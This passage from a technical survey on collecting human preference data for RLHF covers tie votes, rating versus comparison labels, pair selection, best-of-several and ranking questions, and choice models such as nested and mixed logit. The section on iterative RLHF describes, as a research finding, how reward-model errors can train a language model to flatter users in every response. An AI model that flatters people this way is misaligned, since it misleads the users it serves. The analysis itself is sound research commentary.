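The share of "both are bad" votes still rose when Chen and colleagues compared each voter with their own earlier votes, and when they accounted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. People therefore probably became harder to satisfy as they got used to better models. In 14 pairs that appeared often both early and late in the period, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Under the logit rule, this equals a drop of about 0.5 units in the reward of every response relative to the outside option. A developer who combined "both are bad" votes from different years without correcting for this rise would mistake a change in voters' standards for a difference in quality.

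The correction is fairly simple because the change affected most models similarly. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change from votes on other models and subtracted it from the votes on the model they were studying. This reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points.

AI judges may be less likely than people to call a tie or reject both responses. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged pairs of responses and chose a tie, which included cases where both were poor, for only 4.25% of single-turn queries. In Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data, people called a tie or rejected both responses in about 36% of votes.

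### Ratings

Ratings can show whether a response is good, but they miss small differences between responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then compared the two responses to the same prompt. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

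The researchers trained reward models on each kind of data and tested how often they identified the better of two responses. The model trained on comparisons scored 91.5%, and the one trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. A model trained first on the ratings and then on comparisons, with stronger preferences counting for more, did slightly better, at 93.7%. But the test measured only how well the models ranked two responses, not how well they had learned the absolute level of helpfulness.

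Annotators in this study could also answer that neither response was valid. Wang and colleagues excluded those answers from the comparison data, and so discarded direct evidence that both responses were unacceptable.

### Which pairs teach the most

Suppose a response's reward is w·x, where x measures how complete it is and w is the weight annotators put on completeness. If two responses differ by d in completeness, a label has a Fisher information about w of

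p(1 − p)·d²

where p is the chance that the annotator prefers the more complete response. This is the earlier formula for a pair of hotels. The table shows the results for w = 1.

| Difference in completeness | Chance of preferring the more complete response | Information | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 | 40,100 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.439 | 228 |
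| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 22,000 |

Nearly identical responses provide little information because d is small, and pairs in which one response is obviously better provide little because 1 − p is small. In the most informative pair, the responses differ enough that annotators usually prefer the same one, but about one in 12 choices goes the other way. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a reward model may learn to prefer a certain format without learning to recognise subtle falsehoods.

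A close choice can still be very informative if the responses differ in more than one way. If one response is much more complete, the other is much easier to read, and annotators split evenly, their labels show how much completeness they would give up for readability.

This complicates the common advice to discard ambiguous pairs. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that reward models performed worse as more of their training pairs had preference probabilities near 50%, and suggested filtering such pairs out. But it created the ambiguity by replacing the true preference probabilities of some pairs with values between 40% and 60%. The experiment therefore shows that corrupted labels do harm, not that naturally ambiguous pairs are useless.

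Studies disagree about whether it matters if both responses in a training pair are good. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs with similar gaps in quality and found that training on high-scoring pairs improved overall results by 9.35 points more than training on low-scoring pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) found only a weak effect. With 2,000 pairs of each kind, high-quality pairs worked slightly better for one model and slightly worse for another. However, the two responses in each of its pairs had identical scores, so the models may have had little to learn from the labels, whatever the quality of the responses. *AIR* is the more relevant test for developers whose pairs contain one clearly better response.

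### Generating many responses and labelling a few

Generating a response costs much less than paying someone to judge it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore proposes generating many responses and labelling only the most informative pairs. For example, eight responses to one prompt make 28 possible pairs, and a developer might pay to label only one of those pairs.

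Their method represents each response as a list of features, φ, taken from the language model's internal state. In the simplest version, a set of chosen pairs has the *information matrix*

Σ = β² · average of (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ

This matrix shows how well the pairs cover each difference between responses. It leaves out p(1 − p), which the developer doesn't know before collecting labels. The proof of the upper bound below replaces this term with its maximum of 1/4, so the method may overvalue pairs with an obvious winner.

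A second matrix, I, measures how strongly each feature affects what the model writes. Han and colleagues choose pairs that minimise the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of I·Σ⁻¹. This criterion penalises uncertainty more for features that strongly affect the model's behaviour.

Suppose there are two features, completeness and tone, with weights of 4 and 1 in I, and that each pair differs by one unit in only one of them. If a share q of the pairs differ in completeness, the trace is proportional to

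4/q + 1/(1 − q)

| Share of pairs that differ in completeness | Value to minimise |
|---|---|
| 10% | 41.1 |
| 50% | 10.0 |
| 67% | 9.0 |
| 90% | 14.4 |

The best split uses two thirds of the labels for completeness. If 90% of the pairs differ only in tone, the developer needs about 4.6 times as many labels for the same result.

Han and colleagues prove that, with n labels, the gap between the model trained with DPO and the best possible model is at most a constant times the trace of I·Σ⁻¹ divided by n. They also prove that no method can make the average gap smaller than a different constant times the same quantity. The two bounds match apart from the constants, so the trace is the right thing to minimise. Both results require enough labels and several assumptions about the model, including that the features can represent the best possible behaviour. I and Σ can depend on the behaviour the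 developer is trying to learn, so in practice the method calculates them from the model before training. In theory, this works well if training doesn't change the model much.

In simulations with 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, the method reduced the gap by 4–44% compared with one existing selection method and by 58–61% compared with another. The researchers then tested it on real language models in two settings.

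- On IMDb film reviews, they trained GPT-2-large with 175 labels. In one test they chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with one pair of responses, and in another they chose one of the 28 pairs for each of 175 prompts. In both cases, the selected pairs gave a better balance between positive reviews and staying close to the original model.
- On Anthropic-HH, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 existing pairs. GPT-4.1 judged the model's responses against the preferred responses in the dataset. The model trained on selected pairs won more often in both cases, at all three levels of randomness tested.

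The paper shows these gains in graphs without stating their size. Each win rate on Anthropic-HH comes from 500 prompts, so its standard error is about 2 percentage points. The consistent direction of the results is therefore more convincing than any single comparison. The baseline in both settings was an arbitrary selection of pairs, which is easy to beat. The Anthropic-HH test also started from pairs that people had already labelled, so it tested the choice of pairs but not the benefit of generating more responses.

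### Responses the model rarely writes

Selecting pairs cannot help if the useful responses are missing from the pool. If a model writes a certain kind of response once in 10,000 attempts, a pool of eight responses has a 0.08% chance of containing one, and a pool of 1,000 has a 9.5% chance. Han and colleagues simulated choosing pairs according to how often the model would write each response. This method performed poorly and barely improved with more labels.

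Training can still make these rare responses common. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) describes RLHF as tilting the original model's distribution toward responses with higher rewards. With β = 0.1, the value in the paper's Anthropic-HH experiment, raising one response's reward by 1 multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If all responses otherwise have equal rewards, this raises the response's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 69% in the ideal model. A reward model that overrates an unlabelled response by just 1 can therefore make the trained model write it much more often.

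Zhu, Jordan and Jiao had already shown in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) that this problem can persist however many labels a developer collects. They assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and estimate the weights by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. With more labels, the estimate becomes accurate for the kinds of difference between responses that the labels cover. But in some cases, a model that always gives the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 units of reward on average, regardless of the number of labels.

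For example, suppose annotators compare responses A and B thousands of times but compare C only once, with A. If C's reward is 1 lower than A's, C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If C wins, maximum likelihood will rank it first, and more comparisons between A and B won't correct the mistake.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a *pessimistic* method avoids this failure by lowering its scores for responses that the data cover poorly. Its loss shrinks as 1/√n, provided the labels cover good responses well enough. The method guards against overrated responses, but it can't find an excellent response that nobody has compared with anything. They suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the original model is one way to introduce pessimism.

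### Retraining on the model's own responses

Developers can also improve coverage by collecting labels on the trained model's new responses and updating the reward model. If training has made an overrated response common, annotators will see it and their labels can correct its score. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that repeating this process can instead reinforce the reward model's errors.

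The language model's responses affect both its current reward and the data used to train the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues derive a formula for the combined effect by adding a second term to the usual reward. This term measures how training on a response would change the language model's later scores. If the reward model overrates a response, an accurate judgment of it will tend to lower those scores, so the second term discourages the language model from producing it. Standard methods omit this term and keep pushing the language model towards whatever the current reward model overrates. In small experiments, this failure was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent people's real preferences.

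Pairwise labels can make such errors harder to detect. Suppose the reward model overrates flattery, and training makes the language model flatter the user in every response. Annotators then compare two equally flattering responses, so their labels don't show whether they like flattery. They could show that they dislike it by rejecting both responses, or by preferring a less flattering response from an older model.

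Gauthier and colleagues propose adding an approximation of the missing term as a penalty during training. The penalty prevented the failure in simulations and produced better responses in a test with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Their proofs assume that each dataset has a single best-fitting reward model, which is generally not true of large neural networks. The evidence that the penalty would work at larger scales is therefore limited.

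## Is it better to ask for the best of several responses?

For short items, picking the best of three or four reveals slightly more about an annotator's preferences per second than choosing between two. With long responses, annotators spend most of their time reading, so ranking several responses makes better use of that time. These gains for the time spent are much smaller than the gains per question, and careless answers can cancel them.

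### Information per question

Suppose again that a response's reward is its completeness x times a weight w. The responses are random draws from a pool in which x has variance v. If w is close to zero, annotators pick each of K responses about equally often. The Fisher information about w from one pick is then the average variance of x within the set:

I(pick) = v · (1 − 1/K)

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of picks from a shrinking set. Adding up the information from these picks gives

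I(ranking) = v · (K − (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K))

With two responses, both formulas give v/2. By these formulas, picking the best of four responses gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise comparisons, and picking the best of any number gives at most as much as two. A pick can exceed that limit, up to the log₂ K ceiling, if one response is clearly better than the rest. Ranking four responses gives as much information as 3.8 pairwise comparisons, and ranking ten gives as much as 14.

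### Information per second

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of question for teaching a computer which words have positive connotations. In a label question, the person sees one word and says whether it is positive or negative. In a pick, the person sees several words, chooses the most positive or most negative one, and labels it. In a ranking, the person puts all the words in order and marks where the positive ones end.

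The researchers simulated answers by drawing a score for each word from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of people's ratings of that word. After each answer, the system updated its estimate and chose the words expected to provide the most information next. The researchers also timed people recruited online, who took about 4.01 + 0.63K seconds to pick from K words and about −0.32 + 4.41K seconds to rank them.

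| Question | Seconds | Ceiling in bits | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.37 | 1.0 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four words and label the pick | 6.5 | 3.0 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the dividing line | 17.3 | 6.9 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Multiplying the time per question by the number of questions shows that picking takes slightly less time in total than ranking, but the difference is too small to mean much. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of questions needed as about 500 picks, which would take 54 minutes, or 196 rankings, which would take 57. When the system chose words at random, it needed about 700 picks (76 minutes) or 315 rankings (91 minutes).

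The paper lists about 4.3 bits for a ranking of four, but its own formula gives 6.9. Four words have 24 possible orders and the dividing line can go in five places, which makes 120 possible answers, or log₂ 120 = 6.9 bits. The higher figure also fits the results better, because the system needed 2.8 times fewer picks and 6.9 times fewer rankings than labels, close to the ratios of the ceilings.

The time for a label, 4.37 seconds, is less certain than the other two because the researchers timed only picks and rankings. It is about the average of what the two fitted lines predict for a single word. The comparison between picks and rankings doesn't depend on it.

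Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also predicted how much information each question would provide per second. Their predictions favour rankings over picks at every set size, but the total times in the table do not. They based the predictions on information gains estimated from a few rounds of questions, whereas the total times reflect how many questions the system needed to reach 75% accuracy.

A second test used more than 20,000 landscape photographs and simulated annotators based on people's ratings of the photographs' beauty. Ranking four photographs at a time took 84% fewer questions than labeling to reach 63% accuracy. The researchers didn't time people on this task, so the saving in time is unknown.

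### How many options to show

For words, picks were predicted to give the most information per second with three options, while the predicted rate for rankings kept rising up to ten options, the largest number considered. Combining the Fisher information formulas with the measured times gives a similar pattern.

| Question | Worth in pairs | Seconds | Information per second, relative to a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
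| Pick from two | 1.0 | 5.3 | 1.00 |
| Pick from four | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.21 |
| Pick from ten | 1.8 | 10.3 | 0.92 |
| Rank four | 3.8 | 17.3 | 1.17 |
| Rank ten | 14.1 | 43.8 | 1.70 |

In the simulations too, picks from ten words reduced the error faster per question than picks from three, but more slowly per second. Rankings of ten did well on both measures, though their advantage was smaller per second.

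However, the longest list in the timing study had eight words, so the 43.8 seconds for ten words is an extrapolation. A curve in which time grows with the square of the number of words fits the data almost as well and predicts 52 seconds for ten, which would lower the relative information per second from 1.70 to 1.44.

AI responses take much longer to read than single words. Suppose an annotator needs 30 seconds to read each response and five seconds to decide. Comparing two responses takes 65 seconds and picking the best of four takes 125. When the responses are about equally good, picking the best of four provides only 0.78 times as much information per second as comparing two. Ranking all four provides 1.6 times as much per second as comparing two, if sorting them takes another 30 seconds. An annotator who has already spent two minutes reading four responses can give much more information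 by ranking them than by naming only the best.

### Effort and errors

Simulated annotators don't get tired or careless towards the end of a long list. In the timing study, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues included five easy two-word questions of each kind to check attention. After quality checks, they removed 18 of the 101 participants from the data on picks and 38 from the data on rankings. A ranking has more parts to get wrong, so this doesn't show that people ranked carelessly. But a developer who discards that many annotators loses some of the time that rankings save.

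Noise can also cancel the gain. When the options are about equally good, Fisher information is proportional to the square of the precision b. A pick from four words therefore loses its advantage over a pair if precision falls by more than 9%, and a ranking of ten does if it falls by more than 23%. Such drops are plausible, since people in some of the earlier experiments chose much less precisely from larger sets. A four-way question can also lead to errors in the reward model when some of the options are near-duplicates.

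A fair comparison should also let the system choose its pairs well. Comparing every pair among 15 options takes 105 questions, many of them between options that are clearly not the best. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) propose updating the ranking after each answer, then comparing the current leader with the highest-ranked option it hasn't yet been compared with. In their method, people also say how strongly they prefer one option to the other.

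Their system stops asking questions when it estimates at most a 10% chance that the leading option is more than 5% worse than the best one. In simulations with a cap on the number of questions, this rule saved 11–36% of the comparisons that came after an initial set. In at most 9.5% of the runs it stopped, the leading option was more than 5% worse than the best.

If the learner wants only the favourite and people choose without noise, a single pick is faster than a series of pairwise comparisons. At the measured speeds, finding the favourite of eight words takes about 37 seconds with seven pairwise comparisons and about nine seconds with one pick from all eight.

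### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Developers who collect rankings sometimes split them into pairs for training. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022, annotators ranked several responses to each prompt. OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four responses became six pairs. It then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the pairs.

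These pairs are not independent evidence. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C, but splitting the ranking into pairs counts this as a separate comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that a developer can recover the correct reward weights from either the pairs or the whole rankings, assuming that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. Fitting whole rankings is *asymptotically more efficient*, meaning that its estimates have a smaller variance when the dataset is large, because it uses the actual probability of each ranking instead of treating overlapping pairs as independent.

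The formulas above can show how large the advantage is when the responses are about equally good.

| Responses ranked | Pairs after splitting | Worth in independent pairs if fitted whole | Worth if split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 45 | 14.1 | 12.3 |

A developer who splits rankings into pairs needs about 4% more rankings of three responses, 6% more rankings of four or 15% more rankings of ten to match the accuracy of fitting whole rankings. In this example, the increase never exceeds a third, however long the rankings are. Overconfidence is a larger problem, because treating the 45 pairs from each ranking of ten as independent gives a standard error about half its true size.

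An efficiency advantage of a few per cent is hard to detect in practice. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) tested both methods by training a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranked sets of three, four or five pictures by how close the arm was to completing its task. The researchers trained reward models on either the whole rankings or the pairs they implied.

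With rankings of five, whole rankings led to success rates of 81% for the drawer, 54% for the door and 26% for the button. Split rankings led to 89%, 47% and 7%. The difference for the button was significant before correction for nine comparisons (p = 0.045) but not after (p = 0.405). Each result came from only five training runs, which often differed widely, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for either method.

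Rankings didn't clearly beat ordinary pairwise questions either. With four questions per round, pairs led to success rates of 89%, 39% and 38%, even though they covered only eight pictures per round and rankings of five covered 20. When the researchers asked for just one ranking of three per round, success on the drawer task averaged 49%. This is unsurprising, since a ranking of three is worth only about 2.3 pairs when the options are similar, and the pairwise method asked for four pairs.

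Katkuri and colleagues also report that Lee, Yi and Oh, whose guarantee for longer rankings appeared earlier, got better experimental results when they split rankings than when they fitted the same rankings whole. Splitting was also faster to compute. Whole rankings have a theoretical advantage, but other features of training can matter more.

### Training on ranked choices

Tang and Feng propose *Ranked Choice Preference Optimization*, which extends DPO to data that record the best response, or the top few in order, from a larger set. It works with different models of choice, including the logit rule and Mallows-RMJ. Under Mallows-RMJ, the chance of picking a response falls by a constant factor with each place down the order, however much the responses differ in quality. If the factor is one half, the best of five responses has a 52% chance of being picked and the second best has a 26% chance.

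The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, generating five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. A separate reward model, not a person, scored all five, and the researchers used its scores to construct each type of feedback. Ordinary DPO used the best and worst of the five. GPT-4.1-mini then compared the trained models' answers to 805 test prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

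| Feedback | Choice model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of five (DPO) | Bradley–Terry | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Best and worst of five | Mallows-RMJ | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Best of five | Logit | 48.1% | 41.3% |
| Best of five | Mallows-RMJ | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| Top two of five, in order | Logit | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| Top two of five, in order | Mallows-RMJ | 53.0% | 42.0% |
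| Top two of five, split into pairs | Bradley–Terry | 38.5% | 33.0% |

The best version won 12.8 percentage points more often than DPO, but 8.5 points of that gain came from changing the choice model while using the same pairs. Adjusting for length reduced the total gain to 0.7 points, so much of the improvement may reflect a preference for longer answers.

The choice of judge also mattered. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, the best version had a win rate of 37.2% and DPO had 32.6% when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the win rates were 25.8% and 25.9%. When the starting model was Gemma-2-9B, a small gain remained under GPT-5-mini, from 49.4% to 51.0%, but it was within the margin of error.

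Splitting the top-two rankings into pairs produced the worst results of the methods in the table. It also took 11.5 hours of training, compared with 3.5 for using the rankings directly. The drop in performance is much larger than the efficiency loss that Zhu and colleagues describe, so something else probably went wrong. For example, the model may have overfitted to responses that appeared in several pairs.

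More detailed rankings didn't always help. With five responses, the win rate was 53.0% when ranking the top two, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the top four. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker responses is harder to judge and may add noise. Their results can't show whether the extra detail would be worth an annotator's time, because the reward model had already scored every response.

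### Comparing groups

Another way to collect more preferences is to ask people to compare groups of options. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for training simulated robots. The interface clusters videos of similar movements, the user picks the better of two groups, and the system turns that choice into several preferences between individual videos.

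Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each. They gave 86.7% more preferences with groups, with an error rate of 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The robots trained on their group comparisons scored 60.9% higher on average, but the study was too small for this difference to be statistically significant. Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and useful, but the pairwise one as easier to use.

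The researchers also simulated users on six tasks. A simulated user who explored the videos and chose which groups to compare produced robots that scored 69.34% higher, on a normalised scale, than those produced by pairwise comparisons. When an algorithm chose the groups, the gain was 41.3% and not statistically significant.

Much of this advantage came from the number of preferences. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave every method the same number, groups chosen by the algorithm did significantly worse than pairs. Preferences derived from the same group comparison overlap, like pairs split from a ranking, so each one adds less information than a separate judgment. Groups chosen by the simulated user still did better than pairs on average, but the difference was no longer significant. Letting users choose what to compare may therefore be part of the benefit.

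### Showing more items to customers

A seller wants to learn what customers like without losing many sales in the meantime. Its regret is the revenue it loses compared with a seller who knew customers' tastes from the start. Agrawal and colleagues prove that for N products, T customers and at most K products on show, no method can guarantee a regret below a constant times

√(N·T/K)

This bound allows regret to fall as the seller shows more products. But the paper also cites a bound by Chen and Wang, of order √(N·T) when K is less than N/4, which does not allow such a decrease.

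In 2024, Joongkyu Lee and Min-hwan Oh studied products whose utility is a weighted sum of d known features and showed when larger sets help. If every sale earns the same amount and the outside option's utility stays fixed as K grows, the lowest achievable regret is of order d·√(T/K), ignoring logarithmic factors. If products earn different amounts, this regret is of order d·√T in the worst case, so showing more products doesn't help.

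A simple example shows why regret can fall. Suppose a site shows K equally attractive hotels but doesn't know exactly how attractive they are compared with staying at home. Let p be the chance that a traveller books one of them. Under the logit rule with b = 1, each traveller provides a Fisher information of p(1 − p) about the hotels' utility. A small error in the estimated utility changes the predicted booking rate by p(1 − p) times the error. After n travellers, the typical error in the booking rate is therefore

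√(p(1 − p)/n)

If staying at home is as attractive as one hotel, the booking rate p is 50% with one hotel and 99% with 99. Showing 99 hotels instead of one reduces the typical error in the estimated booking rate to about a fifth of its size, although each traveller provides only about a twenty-fifth as much information about utility. This happens because almost everyone books something, so an error in estimated utility has little effect on the estimated booking rate. If staying at home were instead as attractive as all the hotels combined, p would be 50% for any number of hotels K, and the benefit would disappear.

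### The best set to recommend

A site that shows a traveller several hotels may want both to help her find a good one and to learn what she likes. In 2010, Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier proved that the best set of hotels to recommend is also a best set to ask her to choose from, provided that the site asks one question, she answers without noise, and the site then makes a final recommendation.

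Suppose a hotel booking site has a user who is equally likely to want quiet or nightlife. The Harbour has a utility of 10 if she wants quiet and 0 if she wants nightlife. The reverse is true of the Market, and the Airport has a utility of 6 either way. If the site can recommend only one hotel, it should choose the Airport, which has the highest average utility. If it can show two, it should choose the Harbour and the Market, because one of them will always have a utility of 10. Her choice between them also reveals which she wants.

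Asking her to choose between the Harbour and the Airport is equally informative. If she picks the Airport, her choice shows that she wants nightlife, and the site can then recommend the Market. But this is a worse pair to recommend, because without that second recommendation her average utility is only 8.

The proof replaces each option in the question with the hotel the site would recommend if she picked that option. Here the Market replaces the Airport. Recommending the new set is at least as good as asking about the old one, because she can always pick the hotel the site would have recommended. Asking about any set is also at least as good as recommending it, because the site can recommend whatever she picks. The best possible value is therefore the same for asking and recommending. If her choices follow the logit rule, the two goals may not agree exactly, but Viappiani and Boutilier bound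 how much the site can lose by treating them as the same.

Finding the best set can take a lot of computation when the options are combinations of parts, such as computers or travel plans. Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, propose a simpler method that keeps an estimate of the person's taste weights and updates it after each pick:

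new weights = old weights + η · (features of the chosen option − average features of the rejected options)

where η sets the size of each update. Suppose a traveller picks a quiet, expensive hotel over a noisy, cheap one and a noisy, expensive one, with quietness and cheapness scored as −1 or +1. The chosen hotel scores (1, −1) and the rejected ones average (−1, 0), a difference of (2, −1). With η at 0.1, the weight on quiet rises by 0.2 and the weight on cheapness falls by 0.1.

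The method assumes only that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that people are more likely to pick options they like better, so it doesn't require the logit rule. Dragone and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average gap in utility between the best possible option and the best one shown. If the questions remain informative, this bound shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. Picks that contradict the current estimate of a person's preferences improve it most, so over many rounds the method has to balance showing options with high estimated utility against showing options that could reveal errors in the estimate.

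## When do similar options mislead the learner?

Similar options mislead a learner who assumes that each option attracts choices independently of the others. Under the logit rule, adding a near-copy of one option takes the same proportion of choices from every existing option. In practice, the near-copy takes most of its choices from the option it resembles. A learner who overlooks this will underrate any option that appears alongside its near-copies. In RLHF, this mistake can result in a model that writes what the minority prefers.

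### The red bus and the blue bus

Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives the standard example. A commuter can drive or take a bus. Both trips take the same time, and only travel time affects utility, so the logit rule gives each option a 50% chance. If some buses are red and others are blue, and the analyst lists them as separate options, the rule gives the car, the red bus and the blue bus a third each. The predicted share of drivers falls from a half to a third, even though the colour of a bus doesn't affect utility. More plausibly, half of commuters would still drive and a quarter would take each colour of bus.

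If 50% of commuters drive and 25% take each of two buses that differ only in colour, a learner using the logit rule would infer that the car's utility is higher than each bus's by ln 2, or 0.69, even though commuters like driving and taking the bus equally. If the bus riders were split evenly among ten colours of bus, the inferred difference would grow to ln 10, or 2.3.

The error comes from assuming that every option has its own independent noise. A commuter's reasons for taking the bus on a particular day, such as rain or a book she wants to finish, apply to buses of both colours, so the second bus gives her no new reason to leave the car at home.

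### Nested logit

Economists often repair the logit rule by putting similar options into groups called *nests*. In the *nested logit* model, options in the same nest share some of their noise. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how much they share, with 1 meaning none. If the two buses form a nest and V stands for b·u, the chance that a commuter drives is

P(car) = exp(V_car) / (exp(V_car) + (sum over buses j of exp(V_j/λ))^λ)

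When all three options have the same utility, this simplifies to 1/(1 + 2^λ).

| λ | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary logit rule) | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| 0.1 | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| 0 (the limit of identical noise) | 50.0% | 25.0% |

The analyst has to choose the nests. This is easy for buses but harder for hotels, which might be close substitutes because they share a district, price range or chain. The model also needs data on choices from different sets of options. If every commuter has the same three options, a λ of 1 with a utility lead of 0.69 for the car fits the observed shares as well as a λ near 0 with no lead. Data from a route with buses of only one colour would distinguish the two, because 67% of commuters there would drive in the first case and 50% in the second.

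### Mixed logit

*Mixed logit* assumes that each person follows the logit rule with her own utilities, and averages the resulting probabilities over the population. Suppose half of commuters value the car 5 units above any bus, and the other half value any bus 5 units above the car. Adding a second colour of bus then reduces the share who drive from 50% to only 49.5%. The population's choices violate IIA even though each commuter's own choices satisfy it.

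This flexibility makes the model harder to fit. The analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution of tastes, and the average over that distribution usually has no exact formula. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* describes how researchers approximate such averages by simulation. The analyst also needs data that show how tastes vary, because an even split between the car and one bus could come from two groups with strong, opposite preferences or from people who don't care which they take.

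*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much data a related model needs. In this *correlated probit* model, utilities follow a normal distribution, and liking one option can go together with liking or disliking any other. The paper proves that no number of pairwise comparisons can fully reveal these correlations. For example, if all the options have the same average utility, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

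Asking for the best of three does reveal them, but the number of questions grows with the square of the number of options, because every pair has to appear together often enough. Lisbon's 1,400 places to stay form 979,300 pairs. The upper bound on the number of questions also depends on how common the rarest ranking of any three options is. If that ranking becomes half as common, the bound rises by a factor of nearly 17 million. When some options are much better than others, some rankings are very rare, so the guarantee has little practical value.

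On real data, the correlated model predicted preferences only modestly better than the logit model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used each model to predict which of two items a person would prefer from how that person had ranked four others. In a survey where everyone ranked the same types of sushi, the correlated model was right 68% of the time and the logit model 66%. The two were about equally accurate on film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens.

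The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. When the menu had room for two types of sushi, the logit model picked two kinds of tuna, which mostly please the same people. The correlated model replaced one with sea urchin, which divides opinion, and more people then found their favourite on the menu.

### Noise or disagreement

Suppose annotators choose a detailed answer over a short one in 60% of comparisons. They may all have the same tastes and choose noisily, or 60% of them may always prefer detail and 40% always prefer brevity. We can't tell which explanation is right from a pairwise comparison, but we can by asking other questions.

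| Question | Same tastes, independent noise | Different tastes, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| One detailed and one short answer | 60% choose detail | 60% choose detail |
| Two detailed answers and one short one | 75% choose detail | 60% choose detail |
| The same pair, shown to the same annotator twice | 52% answer the same way both times | 100% answer the same way both times |

The logit rule is correct under the first explanation but fails under the second. It can also fail for a single person if the random variation in her judgments affects similar options in the same way. For example, an annotator in the mood for detail today will like both detailed answers more.

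In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that standard alignment methods treat conflicting judgments as noisy observations of one shared truth. If the judgments conflict because people actually disagree, fitting a reward model amounts to holding an election, and the formula used to fit it determines whose preferences win.

Disagreement among annotators also limits what pairwise labels can reveal about average tastes. If all annotators follow the logit rule with the same utilities and b = 1, a 60% win rate means that the detailed answer leads by 0.41. But the win rate is also 60% if half of them put the detailed answer ahead by 10 and choose it almost every time, while the other half prefer the short answer by 1.39 and choose the detailed one 20% of the time. The average lead is then 4.3. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and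 Zhang, 2025) proves that even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited labels, no method can keep this kind of error below a fixed limit.

More labels from each annotator would help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator can reveal how tastes vary across a population even when one can't.

### How a 60% majority loses

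*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how a reward model can go wrong when it treats disagreement between people as independent noise. In the paper's example, 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% like another, and people don't care which response of their preferred kind they get. A question shows two responses of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. The majority splits evenly between its two, so each gets 30% of the choices, while the minority's response gets 40%.

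The logit rule fits these shares by giving the minority's response a reward that is ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, higher. If the question had shown one response of each kind, the shares would have been 60% and 40%, and the majority's response would have had the higher reward, by 0.41.

Further training magnifies the error. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier RLHF example, a lead of 0.29 multiplies the odds of the leading response by about 18, so a model that wrote the majority's kind of response two thirds of the time before training would write it only 10% of the time afterwards.

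Xu and colleagues also derive a general condition for this failure. Suppose each question shows K responses from a model that writes the majority's kind with probability ζ. As the number of labels grows, the trained model ends up writing only the minority's kind if the majority's share of the population is below

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K)

F(ζ) is the average share of majority-kind responses in questions that contain both kinds. The majority's kind therefore has to win more often than it would if people picked responses at random in those questions. The table shows the threshold when 80% of the model's responses are of the majority's kind.

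| Responses per question | Share of people the majority needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
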